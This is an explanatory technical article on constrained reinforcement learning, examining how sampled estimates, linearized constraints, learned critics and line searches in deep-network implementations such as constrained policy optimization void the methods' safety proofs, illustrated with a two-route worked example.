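# How approximations void the safety proofs of constrained reinforcement learning in deep networks

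## What does a safety proof in constrained reinforcement learning promise?

In constrained reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a second quantity, the cost, below a set limit. For a warehouse robot, the reward could be the number of parcels it moves in an hour and the cost the number of collisions. Eitan Altman published the standard mathematical treatment of the problem in 1999. Since 2017, researchers have published several methods for training neural networks under such limits, along with safety theorems for those methods. The theorems concern exact quantities, such as the true expected cost of a policy, but the programs people run use estimates and shortcuts. How much of a theorem's guarantee still holds in practice depends first on what the theorem covers, which varies across the field.

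### The constrained problem

A reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy. The advantage A(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, minus V(s), so it compares a with the policy's average behaviour in s.

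A table can hold all of these numbers only in a small problem. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) trains a simulated humanoid whose state has 102 numbers and whose action has 10, all of them continuous. Deep reinforcement learning therefore represents the policy as a neural network that takes in the state and outputs action probabilities, and it often uses a second network, the critic, to estimate values or advantages. In each round of training, the agent acts under its current policy, and the algorithm uses the resulting data to adjust the network's weights. The policy after each round is called an iterate.

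A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs to this picture. Each step brings a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward, and the cost return is the expected discounted sum of the costs:

J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ]

The task is to maximize the expected return J(π) while keeping the expected cost J_C(π) at or below a limit d. Policies that meet this limit are called feasible. Costs have their own value functions and advantages, and a positive cost advantage means that an action has a higher expected cost than the policy's average in that state.

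### An example with two routes

The smallest useful CMDP has a single decision. In each episode, an agent picks one of two routes. Route A gives a reward of 10 and fails with probability 0.10. Route B gives a reward of 4 and never fails. A failure does not reduce the reward but incurs a cost of 1, so the cost return is the probability of failure, which must not exceed d = 0.03.

A policy here is the probability p of taking route A. Its expected reward is 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p, and its probability of failure is 0.10p. The limit requires 0.10p ≤ 0.03, so p ≤ 0.3. Since reward rises with p, the best policy takes route A with probability 0.3 and earns an expected reward of 5.8. Under that policy, route A has an advantage of 10 − 5.8 = 4.2 in reward and 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07 in cost, while route B has advantages of −1.8 and −0.03.

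Neither fixed choice does as well as a random mix of the two. An agent that always takes A fails more than three times as often as the limit allows, and one that always takes B earns only 4 and leaves its failure allowance unused. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the optimal policy of a CMDP is in general random, unlike that of an ordinary decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) mentions randomization in connection with several constraints, but the two-route example requires it with only one.

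The same calculation works for any CMDP with finitely many states and actions, provided that somebody knows its transition probabilities. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. Reward and cost are then both linear in x, and the whole problem becomes a linear program:

- maximize Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)
- subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d and x(s, a) ≥ 0
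- and, for every state s, Σ_a x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′), with the last sum over all s′ and a′

Here ρ is the distribution of starting states and P the transition probabilities. The last line requires visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Standard software solves the program, and the best policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, ·) over all actions. For the two routes, the program reduces to maximizing 10x_A + 4x_B subject to x_A + x_B = 1 and 0.10x_A ≤ 0.03, which again gives x_A = 0.3.

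A problem of this size needs no further safety theorem, because the solution is exact. The difficulty starts when the agent must learn the transition probabilities by acting, or when there are too many states to list. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) wrote in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* that it was unclear how to extend linear programming to either case. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) wrote in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* that the method does not apply once a network replaces the table.

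### The final policy, every policy, or an average

Training a network produces a long series of policies, perhaps thousands, and a theorem has to specify which of them it covers. Milosevic and colleagues distinguish two aims that they think researchers often conflate. Safe convergence requires only the final policy to meet the limit, which is reasonable if training happens in a simulator where failures hurt nobody. Safe exploration requires the agent to meet the limit throughout training, which is necessary for a robot that learns on a factory floor.

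Theorems about the final policy often come from methods that penalize constraint violations and adjust the penalty during learning. Achiam and colleagues observed that such methods guarantee safety only at convergence, not for the policies produced during training, and Chow and colleagues likewise called the resulting policy safe only asymptotically. Because actual training runs are finite, newer theorems state how much computation a given accuracy requires. Lu and colleagues prove that their method brings the final policy within ε of both the best reward and the constraint limit after a number of policy-gradient evaluations that grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, so halving the permitted error multiplies the number of evaluations by about eleven. Their proof covers tabular policies and log-linear policies, whose action scores are weighted sums of fixed features, but not deep networks.

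A per-iterate guarantee is more demanding. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as J_C(π_n) ≤ d for every episode n, under the true dynamics, which the agent does not know. They prove it for an algorithm that keeps a set of sampled models of the world and accepts only policies that satisfy a tightened limit in all of them. The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian, that the true dynamics lie within a known distance of a prior model, and that at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare under every set of dynamics the prior knowledge allows. These assumptions are substantial, but some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an agent that knows nothing cannot certify even its first action. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contains a theorem of the same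 type that also covers the slightly perturbed policies the agent tries in order to learn. With high probability, every iterate stays a fixed margin inside each limit, and every perturbed policy stays at least half that margin inside.

Per-iterate guarantees can also allow some violation. Under the theorem of Achiam and colleagues, each new policy may exceed the limit by up to a stated amount, and the larger that amount, the weaker the guarantee.

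Many theorems cover only the averaged policy, which picks one of the iterates at random at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. They don't cover the last iterate or every iterate individually. Suppose that training on the two routes produces ten iterates, of which seven always take B and three always take A. The averaged policy takes A with probability 0.3, meets the limit exactly and earns 5.8, the best possible. But each of the three iterates that take A fails with probability 0.10. If training stops on one of them and an engineer deploys it, the theorem still holds even though the agent fails at more than three times the permitted rate.

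Engineers normally deploy the last iterate. Running the mixture would require storing every policy from training, and Lu and colleagues add that any single policy drawn from the mixture may violate the constraints badly. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, argue for the same reasons that convergence of the last iterate is the natural goal for theory.

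### What a limit on expected cost leaves open

Even the strongest per-iterate guarantee in this family bounds only an expectation. The best policy for the two routes fails in 3 episodes out of 100 on average, by design. Over 100 episodes, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. Whether that counts as safe depends on what a failure is, which the mathematics doesn't determine.

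An average can hide more when costs vary in size. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten reaches four times the limit. They found a similar pattern in trained agents. On a simulated navigation task with a limit of 25, the policies that constrained policy optimization produced had a mean cost of 19, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139 and accounted for nearly three quarters of the total cost. These figures come from three training runs with 100 test episodes each, so the exact values are imprecise, but the gap between 19 and 139 is too wide to be explained by the small sample.

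*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out that a policy can keep its expected cumulative cost within the limit and still take isolated unsafe actions. Making every step safe requires a constraint on c(s_t, a_t) at each time t, and usually a separate mechanism to enforce it.

With a careful choice of cost, a limit on expected cost can also limit the probability of failure. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers episodes with T + 1 states and a permitted failure probability δ. Each unsafe state costs 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe state costs −δ/(T + 1). Without discounting, these costs add up to the number of unsafe states minus δ, so a limit of zero on the expected total keeps the expected number of unsafe states at or below δ. The probability of entering any unsafe state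 cannot exceed that expected number, so it is also at most δ. However, a policy that rarely fails but visits many unsafe states when it does can meet the probability limit and still exceed the cost limit. With a discount factor below 1, meeting the cost limit guarantees the probability limit only up to a small error, unless the designer tightens the constraint to compensate.

Some theorems also hold only with a certain probability. The result of Vignola and colleagues holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning and of the sampled models. With δ = 0.05, at least nine training runs in ten would keep every policy's expected cost within the limit. Even in those runs, individual episodes can exceed the limit.

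### From the theorem to the program

To train deep networks, programmers replace parts of the proven procedure with things that a computer can do in reasonable time. Five replacements account for most of the distance between theorem and code:

- Sampled costs: the program averages the costs of a finite batch of episodes, where the theorem has the true cost return.
- Linearized constraints: near the current weights, a straight-line approximation takes the place of the curved relation between the network's weights and its cost.
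- Learned critics: a second network, with errors of its own, supplies the values and advantages that the proof takes as exact.
- Penalties: instead of enforcing the limit, the program subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and hopes that the multiple is right.
- Early stopping: loops that the proof runs to convergence end after a fixed number of steps.

Any of these can void the proof. A proof is void when the running algorithm does not meet one of its premises. The conclusion then no longer follows, though it may still be true. Suppose a theorem for the two routes assumes exact knowledge of route A's failure rate, but the program estimates the rate from 100 trial trips. If 12 trips fail, it estimates the rate as 0.12 and sets p = 0.03/0.12 = 0.25. The true probability of failure is then 0.025, which is within the limit. If 8 trips fail, it sets p = 0.03/0.08 = 0.375, and the true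 probability is 0.0375, which exceeds the limit. The premise is false in both cases, but the policy is unsafe only in the second. Without the proof, confidence in the policy's safety has to come from something else, usually a test of the trained policy.

In tests, some methods keep costs near or within the limit and others exceed it. Achiam and colleagues recommended a factor of safety because of the approximations in their method, but found that the method held costs close to the limit on all their tasks. In Tetteh and Fleming's navigation test, the same method kept its mean cost within the limit but earned very little reward. Three other well-known methods earned far more, but their mean costs were 47 to 52, about double the limit.

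A theorem can also be unhelpful when all its premises hold, because its bound may be vacuous, meaning true but so loose that every possible policy meets it. On the two routes, no policy fails with probability above 0.10, so a proof that the failure probability is at most 0.20 is correct but rules out no policy. Similarly, in a larger problem where each step costs at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted costs sum to at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so every policy satisfies an upper bound of 100 or more on the cost return.

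## What does the theorem behind constrained policy optimization guarantee?

Achiam and colleagues (2017) proved a general inequality about the costs of any two policies. This inequality bounds how far constrained policy optimization (CPO) may exceed the cost limit at each update. CPO needs the inequality because the programmer has data only from the current policy π and must predict the cost of a changed policy π′ before any agent has run it.

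### Predicting the cost of a new policy

The derivation starts from an exact identity, for which Achiam and colleagues cite a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C(s, a)], with s from d^π′ and a from π′

Here A_C is the cost advantage under the old policy π, and d^π′ is the new policy's state distribution, the share of discounted time the agent spends in each state under π′. The identity holds because A_C(s, a) is the expected value of c + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the old policy's value function for cost and s′ is the next state. In the discounted sum of these terms along an episode, each step's V(s′) cancels the next step's V(s), which leaves the new policy's total discounted cost minus the old policy's expected cost from the starting state.

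The two-route example confirms this. If the old policy takes route A with probability 0.25, its cost return is 0.025, and the cost advantages are 0.075 for A and −0.025 for B. A new policy that takes A with probability 0.3 has an expected advantage of 0.3 × 0.075 − 0.7 × 0.025 = 0.005, which is exactly the difference between its cost return of 0.03 and the old policy's 0.025.

In a longer problem the identity is of no direct use, because it requires the new policy's state distribution and the data come from the old one. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason why nobody can optimize the expression directly. Achiam and colleagues therefore put d^π in the place of d^π′ and keep everything else. The result is the surrogate for the new cost return:

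J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C(s, a)], with s from d^π and a from π′

The surrogate is exact for a single decision, since the agent faces the same choice under every policy. It becomes inaccurate once earlier actions affect which states come later. Suppose that on route A the agent must also decide whether to drive fast, which fails half the time, or slowly, which never fails. The old policy takes A with probability 0.3 and then drives fast with probability 0.2, so it fails with probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03. A new policy doubles both probabilities, to 0.6 and 0.4, and fails with probability 0.12. Without discounting, the surrogate is only 0.09, because it applies the added risk from driving fast more often to the 30% of trips that took route A under the old policy, rather than the 60% that take it under the new one.

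### Bounding the error

The error of the surrogate is a sum over states. Each state contributes the change in its share of the agent's time, multiplied by the expected cost advantage of the new policy there. By Hölder's inequality, the sum cannot exceed the total change in the state distribution times the largest of those expected advantages in absolute value. Achiam and colleagues write this largest value as

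ε_C = max over s of |E[A_C(s, a)]|, with a from π′

In the fast-driving example, the probability of route A rises by 0.3 and the expected advantage there is 0.10. Their product is the missing 0.03.

The total change in the state distribution is still unknown, but it depends on how much the policy itself has changed. The proof measures that change by total variation distance, D_TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Moving from 0.3 to 0.6 on route A is a distance of 0.3. A lemma from Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, then gives

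Σ |d^π′(s) − d^π(s)| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · E[D_TV(s)], with s from d^π

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because one different action can change which states the agent visits for the rest of the episode, and with discounting the rest of an episode counts for up to 1/(1 − γ) steps. Earlier bounds, including one that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, used the maximum distance over all states, which nobody can measure when there are too many states to visit. Schulman's group replaced the maximum with an average in their algorithm, trust region policy optimization, but the replacement had no proof until the 2016 lemma.

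Together these steps give an upper bound on the new cost return:

J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C(s, a)] + 2γε_C/(1 − γ)² · E[D_TV(s)]

Trust region methods limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence rather than the total variation distance, so the proof must convert one bound into the other. Pinsker's inequality bounds D_TV by √(D_KL/2) in each state. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. So if the average KL divergence is at most δ, the average total variation distance is at most √(δ/2), or about 0.07 for δ = 0.01.

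CPO chooses the new policy so that the surrogate is at most d, and only the error term can then push the true cost above the limit. This is Proposition 2 of the 2017 paper:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

The excess does not accumulate across updates, because the proposition measures it from d each time. A later method, conservative safety critics, uses the same inequality.

### The penalized update and CPO

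Achiam and colleagues actually describe two updates, and the one with the stronger guarantee is not the one they run. The penalized update keeps the error term inside the constraint. Writing D for the average KL divergence from the current policy π_k, it requires

J_C(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C(s, a)] + β√D ≤ d, where β = √2 · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

and it subtracts a similar penalty from the reward. The left side is never smaller than the true cost return, so any policy that passes this test also meets the real limit. The current policy always passes if it is feasible, since its own expected advantage and divergence are both zero. A run that begins with a feasible policy therefore stays feasible at every update, and its expected reward never falls.

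The drawback is that learning can be slow. Achiam and colleagues note that the penalties are steep when γ is close to 1, so the steps might be small. In the two-route example with γ = 0.99, raising p from 0.25 by x gains 6x in expected reward but incurs a penalty of 1,188x² in the total variation form. The gain minus the penalty is largest when x is about 0.0025, a twentieth of the distance to the optimal policy at p = 0.3.

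Even that small step relies on knowing the largest expected advantage exactly. A programmer who doesn't know it has to use a fixed upper bound instead, and Achiam proposed M, the largest absolute advantage of the old policy over all states and actions. In any state, a change of policy can raise the expected advantage by at most 2M · D_TV, while the penalty there is 2M · D_TV · γ/(1 − γ). The penalty is therefore larger than the gain for any γ above 0.5, and at γ = 0.99 it is at least 99 times as large. The best update is then to leave the policy unchanged, which satisfies the guarantee that reward will not fall but means the agent learns nothing.

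CPO drops both penalties. It maximizes the surrogate for reward, requires the surrogate for cost to be at most d, and limits the average KL divergence to δ. In the two-route example, it moves from p = 0.25 to p = 0.3 in one update, with a KL divergence of 0.006. The new policy's cost is exactly d, because the surrogate has no error when there is only one decision. With the added choice of fast or slow driving, CPO can accept a policy that exceeds the cost limit.

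*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) accordingly claims "near-constraint satisfaction" in its abstract. Its related-work section, however, claims constraint satisfaction throughout training, which is true of the penalized update but not of CPO. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf write in *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction in the limit of infinite samples. Proposition 2 doesn't support that either, because more samples from the old policy reduce the noise in the surrogate but don't remove the error from using the old state distribution.

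C-TRPO's safety guarantee also applies only to the exact update. The method changes the measure of distance between policies so that the trust region contains only safe ones. If it started from a safe policy and solved each update exactly, it would never violate the constraint. But the distance depends on the expected cost of the proposed policy, which is unknown during the update, so the implementation uses a surrogate instead.

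### What the proof takes as exact

Proposition 2 mainly assumes exact expectations, exact advantages and an exact solution of the update problem. The implementation meets none of these assumptions because it uses sampled costs, a learned critic and a linearized problem whose solution it corrects with a line search. For simplicity, the supplement also restricts the proof to finite state and action sets, but the robots in the experiments have continuous states and actions.

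The theory can allow for an inexact critic, but the bound becomes looser. In the 2016 note, Achiam proved a version of the reward bound for estimated advantages, with an extra term proportional to the critic's largest error in each state. The same argument works for cost. If the critic's error is at most e everywhere, the permitted excess grows by √(2δ) · e/(1 − γ). With the settings of the 2017 experiments, γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, that is about 28e, so an error of 0.1 adds 2.8 to the bound, while the cost limits in those experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10. Proposition 2 leaves this term out. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026), which builds on it, derives the same bound for a method that limits the probability of a high total cost, and states that, like the CPO paper, it ignores errors in estimating advantages and costs.

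The update problem must also have a solution. The penalized update always has one, because the current policy qualifies. In CPO, however, Proposition 2 allows a policy to exceed the cost limit, possibly by so much that no policy in the trust region satisfies the surrogate constraint. CPO then makes an update aimed only at reducing cost. For this update, Tangri and Calliess can prove only that the new cost return is at most the current one plus the error term, so if the current policy is far above the limit, the next one may be too. The claim that CPO inherits a bound on how far reward can fall is also unproven when the current policy exceeds the limit, because its proof assumes that keeping the current policy is allowed.

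### A maximum that nobody can compute in advance

Even when every premise holds, the bound can't be computed without ε_C. This quantity depends on the new policy, which doesn't exist until the update is finished, and is a maximum over all states, including those the agent has never visited. Achiam described estimating the corresponding quantity for reward as the only challenge in implementing the 2016 method, because a worst-case value may make the steps too small and a heuristic value may let performance drop.

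Replacing the new policy's expected advantage with the old policy's largest advantage removes the dependence on the new policy, but the bound still requires a maximum over states. If we know only that the cost lies between 0 and 1, the only certain bound on this maximum is 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible advantage.

The trust region doesn't solve this, because it limits only the average divergence between the old and new policies. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove for text generation that a small total expected divergence does not limit the largest divergence in any single context. In their counterexample, two policies differ by a KL divergence of 1 in one context and agree everywhere else, so the expected divergence approaches zero as that context becomes rarer. Similarly, CPO with δ = 0.01 allows a policy to change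 by a divergence of 1 in states that take up 1% of the agent's discounted time. The new policy may then visit those states more often, which is when the surrogate is least reliable.

### The size of the permitted excess

For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the factor that multiplies ε_C is

√0.02 × 0.99/0.01² ≈ 1,400

A cost of 0 or 1 per step has a discounted return of at most 100. With a limit close to zero, the bound in Proposition 2 exceeds that maximum, and so guarantees nothing, once ε_C is above about 0.07. On the two routes, the update from p = 0.25 to p = 0.3 has an ε_C of 0.005, which gives a bound on the probability of failure of 0.03 + 1,400 × 0.005, or about 7, while the true probability is 0.03.

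The settings in the supplement of the 2017 paper make the bound weaker still. All the experiments used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, which gives a multiplier of about 5,629, while the discounted return for a 0/1 cost can't exceed 200. In the task called Point-Gather, a simulated point collects apples and must avoid eight bombs, each with a cost of 1, in episodes of 15 steps with a cost limit of 0.1. No episode can cost more than 8, and the bound is higher than that once ε_C is above 0.0014, which happens if the new policy's actions in even one state raise the expected number of bombs hit by more than about 1 in 700.

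Shrinking the trust region reduces the multiplier only slowly, because the multiplier is proportional to the square root of δ. At γ = 0.995, δ would have to drop from 0.01 to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to bring the multiplier down to 1.

Later papers confirm that the problem affects this family of bounds, not just one choice of settings. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) proves that the 2015 guarantee of rising reward becomes trivial as γ approaches 1. Li and colleagues work without discounting, where the length T of the sequence takes the place of 1/(1 − γ) and the classical error bound grows with T². For 4,096 steps with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each, that bound is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. Their best new bound for the same example, which requires an additional assumption about the total divergence, is 8.2, still above the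 maximum reward.

This bound is too loose to explain why CPO often stays near the limit in practice. The proof assumes that the changed actions lead the agent to the worst states and keep it there, which most updates don't do. Actual violations are usually far smaller than the theorem permits, but their size has to be measured. Tangri and Calliess tested CPO on three simulated tasks with undiscounted costs, for which the theorem gives no finite bound because the formula's denominator is zero. They required the probability of exceeding a cost threshold to be at most 2%. Over the second half of training, averaged across 30 runs per task, CPO's policies exceeded the threshold with probabilities of 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1%.

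## What does constrained policy optimization compute in place of the proven update?

Proposition 2 applies only to a policy that exactly solves CPO's update problem, and solving it directly is impractical for a neural network with thousands of weights. "Constrained Policy Optimization" instead uses Algorithm 1. In each round, the algorithm collects episodes, estimates a few quantities from them, solves a simplified problem, and shortens the resulting step until it passes a check. Nearly every line of the algorithm departs from Proposition 2, but the resulting errors differ greatly in size.

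### The simplified problem

Algorithm 1 begins by running the current policy and recording a batch of episodes. From the batch it estimates four things:

- g, the gradient of the surrogate reward with respect to the network's weights
- b, the gradient of the surrogate cost
- c, the current cost return minus the limit d
- H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence

This line replaces the theorem's exact expectations with four estimates from a finite batch. It also replaces the exact advantages with approximate ones, because the program calculates g and b using two value networks, one for reward and one for cost, which have their own errors.

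The program then looks for the best change Δ in the weights:

maximize gᵀΔ subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

Constrained policy optimization replaces the surrogate reward and surrogate cost with linear approximations, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. A solution to the approximate problem may violate the surrogate constraint or the KL limit, and Proposition 2 assumes that both hold. Achiam and colleagues justify the replacement by noting that the approximations are good when the KL limit δ is small.

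### Linearization error on the two routes

To apply this to the two-route example, we use a single weight θ in place of the network and set p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), the sigmoid function. The cost return is still 0.10p, and its slope with respect to θ is 0.10p(1 − p).

Suppose the agent starts at θ = −2, where p = 0.119. Its cost return is 0.0119, which is 0.0181 below the limit of 0.03, and the slope of the cost curve is 0.0105. A straight line with that slope reaches the limit after a step of about 1.72. But the true curve gets steeper as p rises towards 0.5, so the step raises p to 0.431 and the true cost to 0.043, almost one and a half times the limit.

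The trust region rules this step out. On the two routes the quadratic term is ½p(1 − p)Δ², and with δ = 0.01 it allows a step of at most 0.44, which takes the agent to p = 0.173 and a cost of 0.017. Nearer the limit, the cost constraint restricts the step before the trust region does. From p = 0.28, the straight line reaches the limit after a step of 0.099, well inside the trust region. The new policy has p = 0.3004, so its true cost exceeds the limit by about 0.00004. For δ = 0.01, the excess is largest when the agent starts near p = 0.24, where it is still only about 0.0005.

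This error comes from the curvature that the linear approximation omits. For small steps, the error grows with the square of the step length, which is roughly proportional to δ, so a programmer can make it as small as necessary by shrinking the trust region.

### Solving for the step

The next line of Algorithm 1 solves the simplified problem with Lagrange multipliers, which act as prices on the two limits. If λ is the price of cost and ν the price of moving away from the current policy (the 2017 paper swaps the letters), the best step is

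Δ = (1/ν) · H⁻¹(g − λb)

With a single cost, a formula gives both Lagrange multipliers, so this line adds no error of its own. CPO calculates them from scratch in every round. When the whole trust region lies on the safe side of the linearized constraint, λ is zero and cost does not affect the update. This happens at p = 0.119, where the agent takes the same step as it would with no cost limit.

The inverse of H is harder to obtain. In the 2017 experiments, the humanoid's policy network has about 9,000 parameters, so H has about 81 million entries. The program uses the conjugate gradient method to approximate H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b through repeated multiplications, without building H. If the method stops before it converges, the step does not exactly solve even the simplified problem.

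### The line search and the errors it misses

Algorithm 1 ends each round with a backtracking line search, which tests the proposed step and, if it fails, shortens it and tests again. A step passes if the new policy meets the surrogate cost constraint and the KL limit, both computed without the linear and quadratic approximations. For example, the quadratic approximation puts the KL divergence of the longest permitted step from p = 0.119 at 0.01, but the true value is 0.012, so the line search shortens the step. It would also reject the step from 0.28 to 0.3004, because the surrogate cost is exact for a single decision. With exact inputs, the accepted policy would therefore meet both limits, though it might not have the highest surrogate reward among the policies that do.

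But the inputs are estimates from the same batch that produced the step. Suppose the true cost return at p = 0.28 is 0.028, but the batch estimate is 0.025. The line search then accepts policies up to p = 0.33, where the estimated cost is 0.03 and the true cost is 0.033. The excess of 0.003 is about 70 times the linearization error from the same starting point. The step is still well inside the trust region, with a KL divergence of 0.006. Shrinking δ would reduce the linearization error but would not correct the estimate. If the estimate stayed too low by the same amount in later rounds, the agent would still reach p = 0.33, in more and smaller steps.

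Achiam and colleagues ran into estimation error themselves. They calculated advantages with generalized advantage estimation, which blends observed costs with a value network's predictions. A setting of 1 relies on the observed costs, and lower settings give the predictions more weight. On the ant and humanoid tasks, a setting of 1 for the cost made the algorithm greatly overestimate the size of the cost gradient and take unsafe steps. They settled on 0.5 after trying three values.

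In the example of the two routes, such an overestimate can do harm by making the correction too small. At p = 0.35 the cost is 0.035, and with the correct slope the linearized constraint brings the agent back to p = 0.302. If the estimated slope is twice the true one, the update makes only half that correction and stops at p = 0.325, where the cost is still well above the limit.

### When no permitted step reaches the limit

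On the two routes with δ = 0.01, no step in the trust region satisfies the linearized constraint when p is above about 0.37. For such policies, CPO's cost-reducing update is the longest permitted step in the direction that reduces cost fastest:

Δ = −√(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b

An untrained agent might choose between the routes with equal probability, which gives a cost of 0.05. Two cost-reducing steps lower the cost to 0.043 and then 0.036. A normal update is then possible and lowers the cost to 0.0303. Proposition 2 does not cover the two cost-reducing steps, because the policies they produce do not solve the update problem.

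### Cost shaping as a safety margin

As a factor of safety, Achiam and colleagues recommend constraining a larger cost than the real one. They add a non-negative term to the cost of each step and keep the limit d unchanged. In their experiments, the extra term is the predicted probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. A small network makes the prediction and is retrained in every round.

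The shaped cost is an upper bound on the real cost even if the network is inaccurate, because the network's output is never negative. So if the shaped cost return is at most d, the real one is too. In the two-route example, an extra cost of 0.02 for route A would tighten the constraint to 0.12p ≤ 0.03, or p ≤ 0.25. The true cost would then be 0.025, which is 0.005 below the limit, and the expected reward would be 5.5 instead of 5.8. That margin would absorb an estimation error of 0.003, but the theory doesn't relate the size of the margin to the size of the errors. A poor prediction network can make the margin too small, or so large that the agent gets little reward.

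### The experiments of 2017

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO in simulation on Gather, with its apples and bombs, and on Circle, where the agent earns reward for running around a large circle but incurs a cost outside a narrow safe zone. They trained two robots, a point mass and a four-legged "ant", on both tasks, and a third, the humanoid, only on Circle. All the policy networks had two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 units. The point-mass results average 5 training runs with different random seeds, and the others average 10.

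CPO held the cost return almost exactly at the limit in the two point-mass tasks and approximately at the limit in the other three. A comparison method that used the same trust region but learned its penalty weight on cost gradually usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. In the ant's Circle task, the comparison method's cost stayed near the limit until about the 350th round, then rose sharply when the ant learned to run.

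These learning curves show the shaped cost, except in the point mass's Gather task, which had no shaping. They are a fair test of whether CPO controls the quantity it constrains, but they don't show how far the real cost was below the limit. Averaging over seeds can also hide a run that exceeded the limit if another stayed below it.

A separate comparison measured the real cost with and without shaping. Without shaping, CPO narrowly missed the limit. Shaping generally improved compliance and, according to Achiam and colleagues, made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error. The combined error of Algorithm 1 was therefore small on these tasks, but good compliance with the real limit depended partly on a margin that isn't in the proposition.

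### The Safety Gym result

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested CPO more broadly on OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated tasks for comparing constrained methods. The layouts of its 18 benchmark tasks change at random in every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing one safe path. The paper recommends measuring the final policy's reward and cost, and the average cost over the whole of training. To the researchers' surprise, CPO performed poorly compared with Lagrangian methods, which adjust a penalty on cost during training and have no counterpart to Proposition 2. The finding is somewhat more credible because Joshua Achiam was also the lead author of the CPO paper.

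Milosevic and colleagues later explained that CPO tends to swing back and forth across the limit because the estimated cost advantages are noisy and because the constraint has no effect until the policy is close to the limit, as at p = 0.119 on the two routes. The agent therefore approaches the limit without slowing down, and any correction depends on noisy estimates from a single batch.

### Successors to CPO

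*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020), a later trust region method, splits the update into two steps. It first takes the best step for reward within the trust region, ignoring cost. If the resulting policy violates the linearized cost constraint, PCPO moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. It needs no line search and no separate rule for policies far above the cost limit, but it keeps the sampled estimates, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate gradient method.

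The second step can leave the trust region. From p = 0.5, PCPO moves to p = 0.310 in one update, whereas CPO needs three updates to get close to the limit. The quadratic estimate of the KL divergence is 0.08, eight times δ, and linearization causes an excess cost of 0.001. Yang and colleagues prove the same bound as Proposition 2 for updates from a feasible policy, and a looser one for updates from an infeasible policy. In this example, the looser bound permits three times the excess for the same ε_C.

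C-TRPO changes the measure of distance so that cost affects the step long before the policy reaches the limit. Milosevic and colleagues prove a bound of the same form as CPO's, with a smaller effective δ. The implementation still approximates the new distance with a quadratic and relies on a line search and estimated costs. With δ = 0.01 and the distance and weighting from their experiments, the quadratic alone would take the agent from p = 0.28 to p = 0.327, and only the line search keeps it within the limit.

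When an update does exceed the cost limit, C-TRPO reduces cost until the estimate falls to 80% of the limit, which adds a margin, and only then returns to optimizing reward. Milosevic and colleagues tested the method without this rule and concluded that both the rule and the new distance reduce violations. They also found that performance depends closely on accurate estimates of cost values and advantages.

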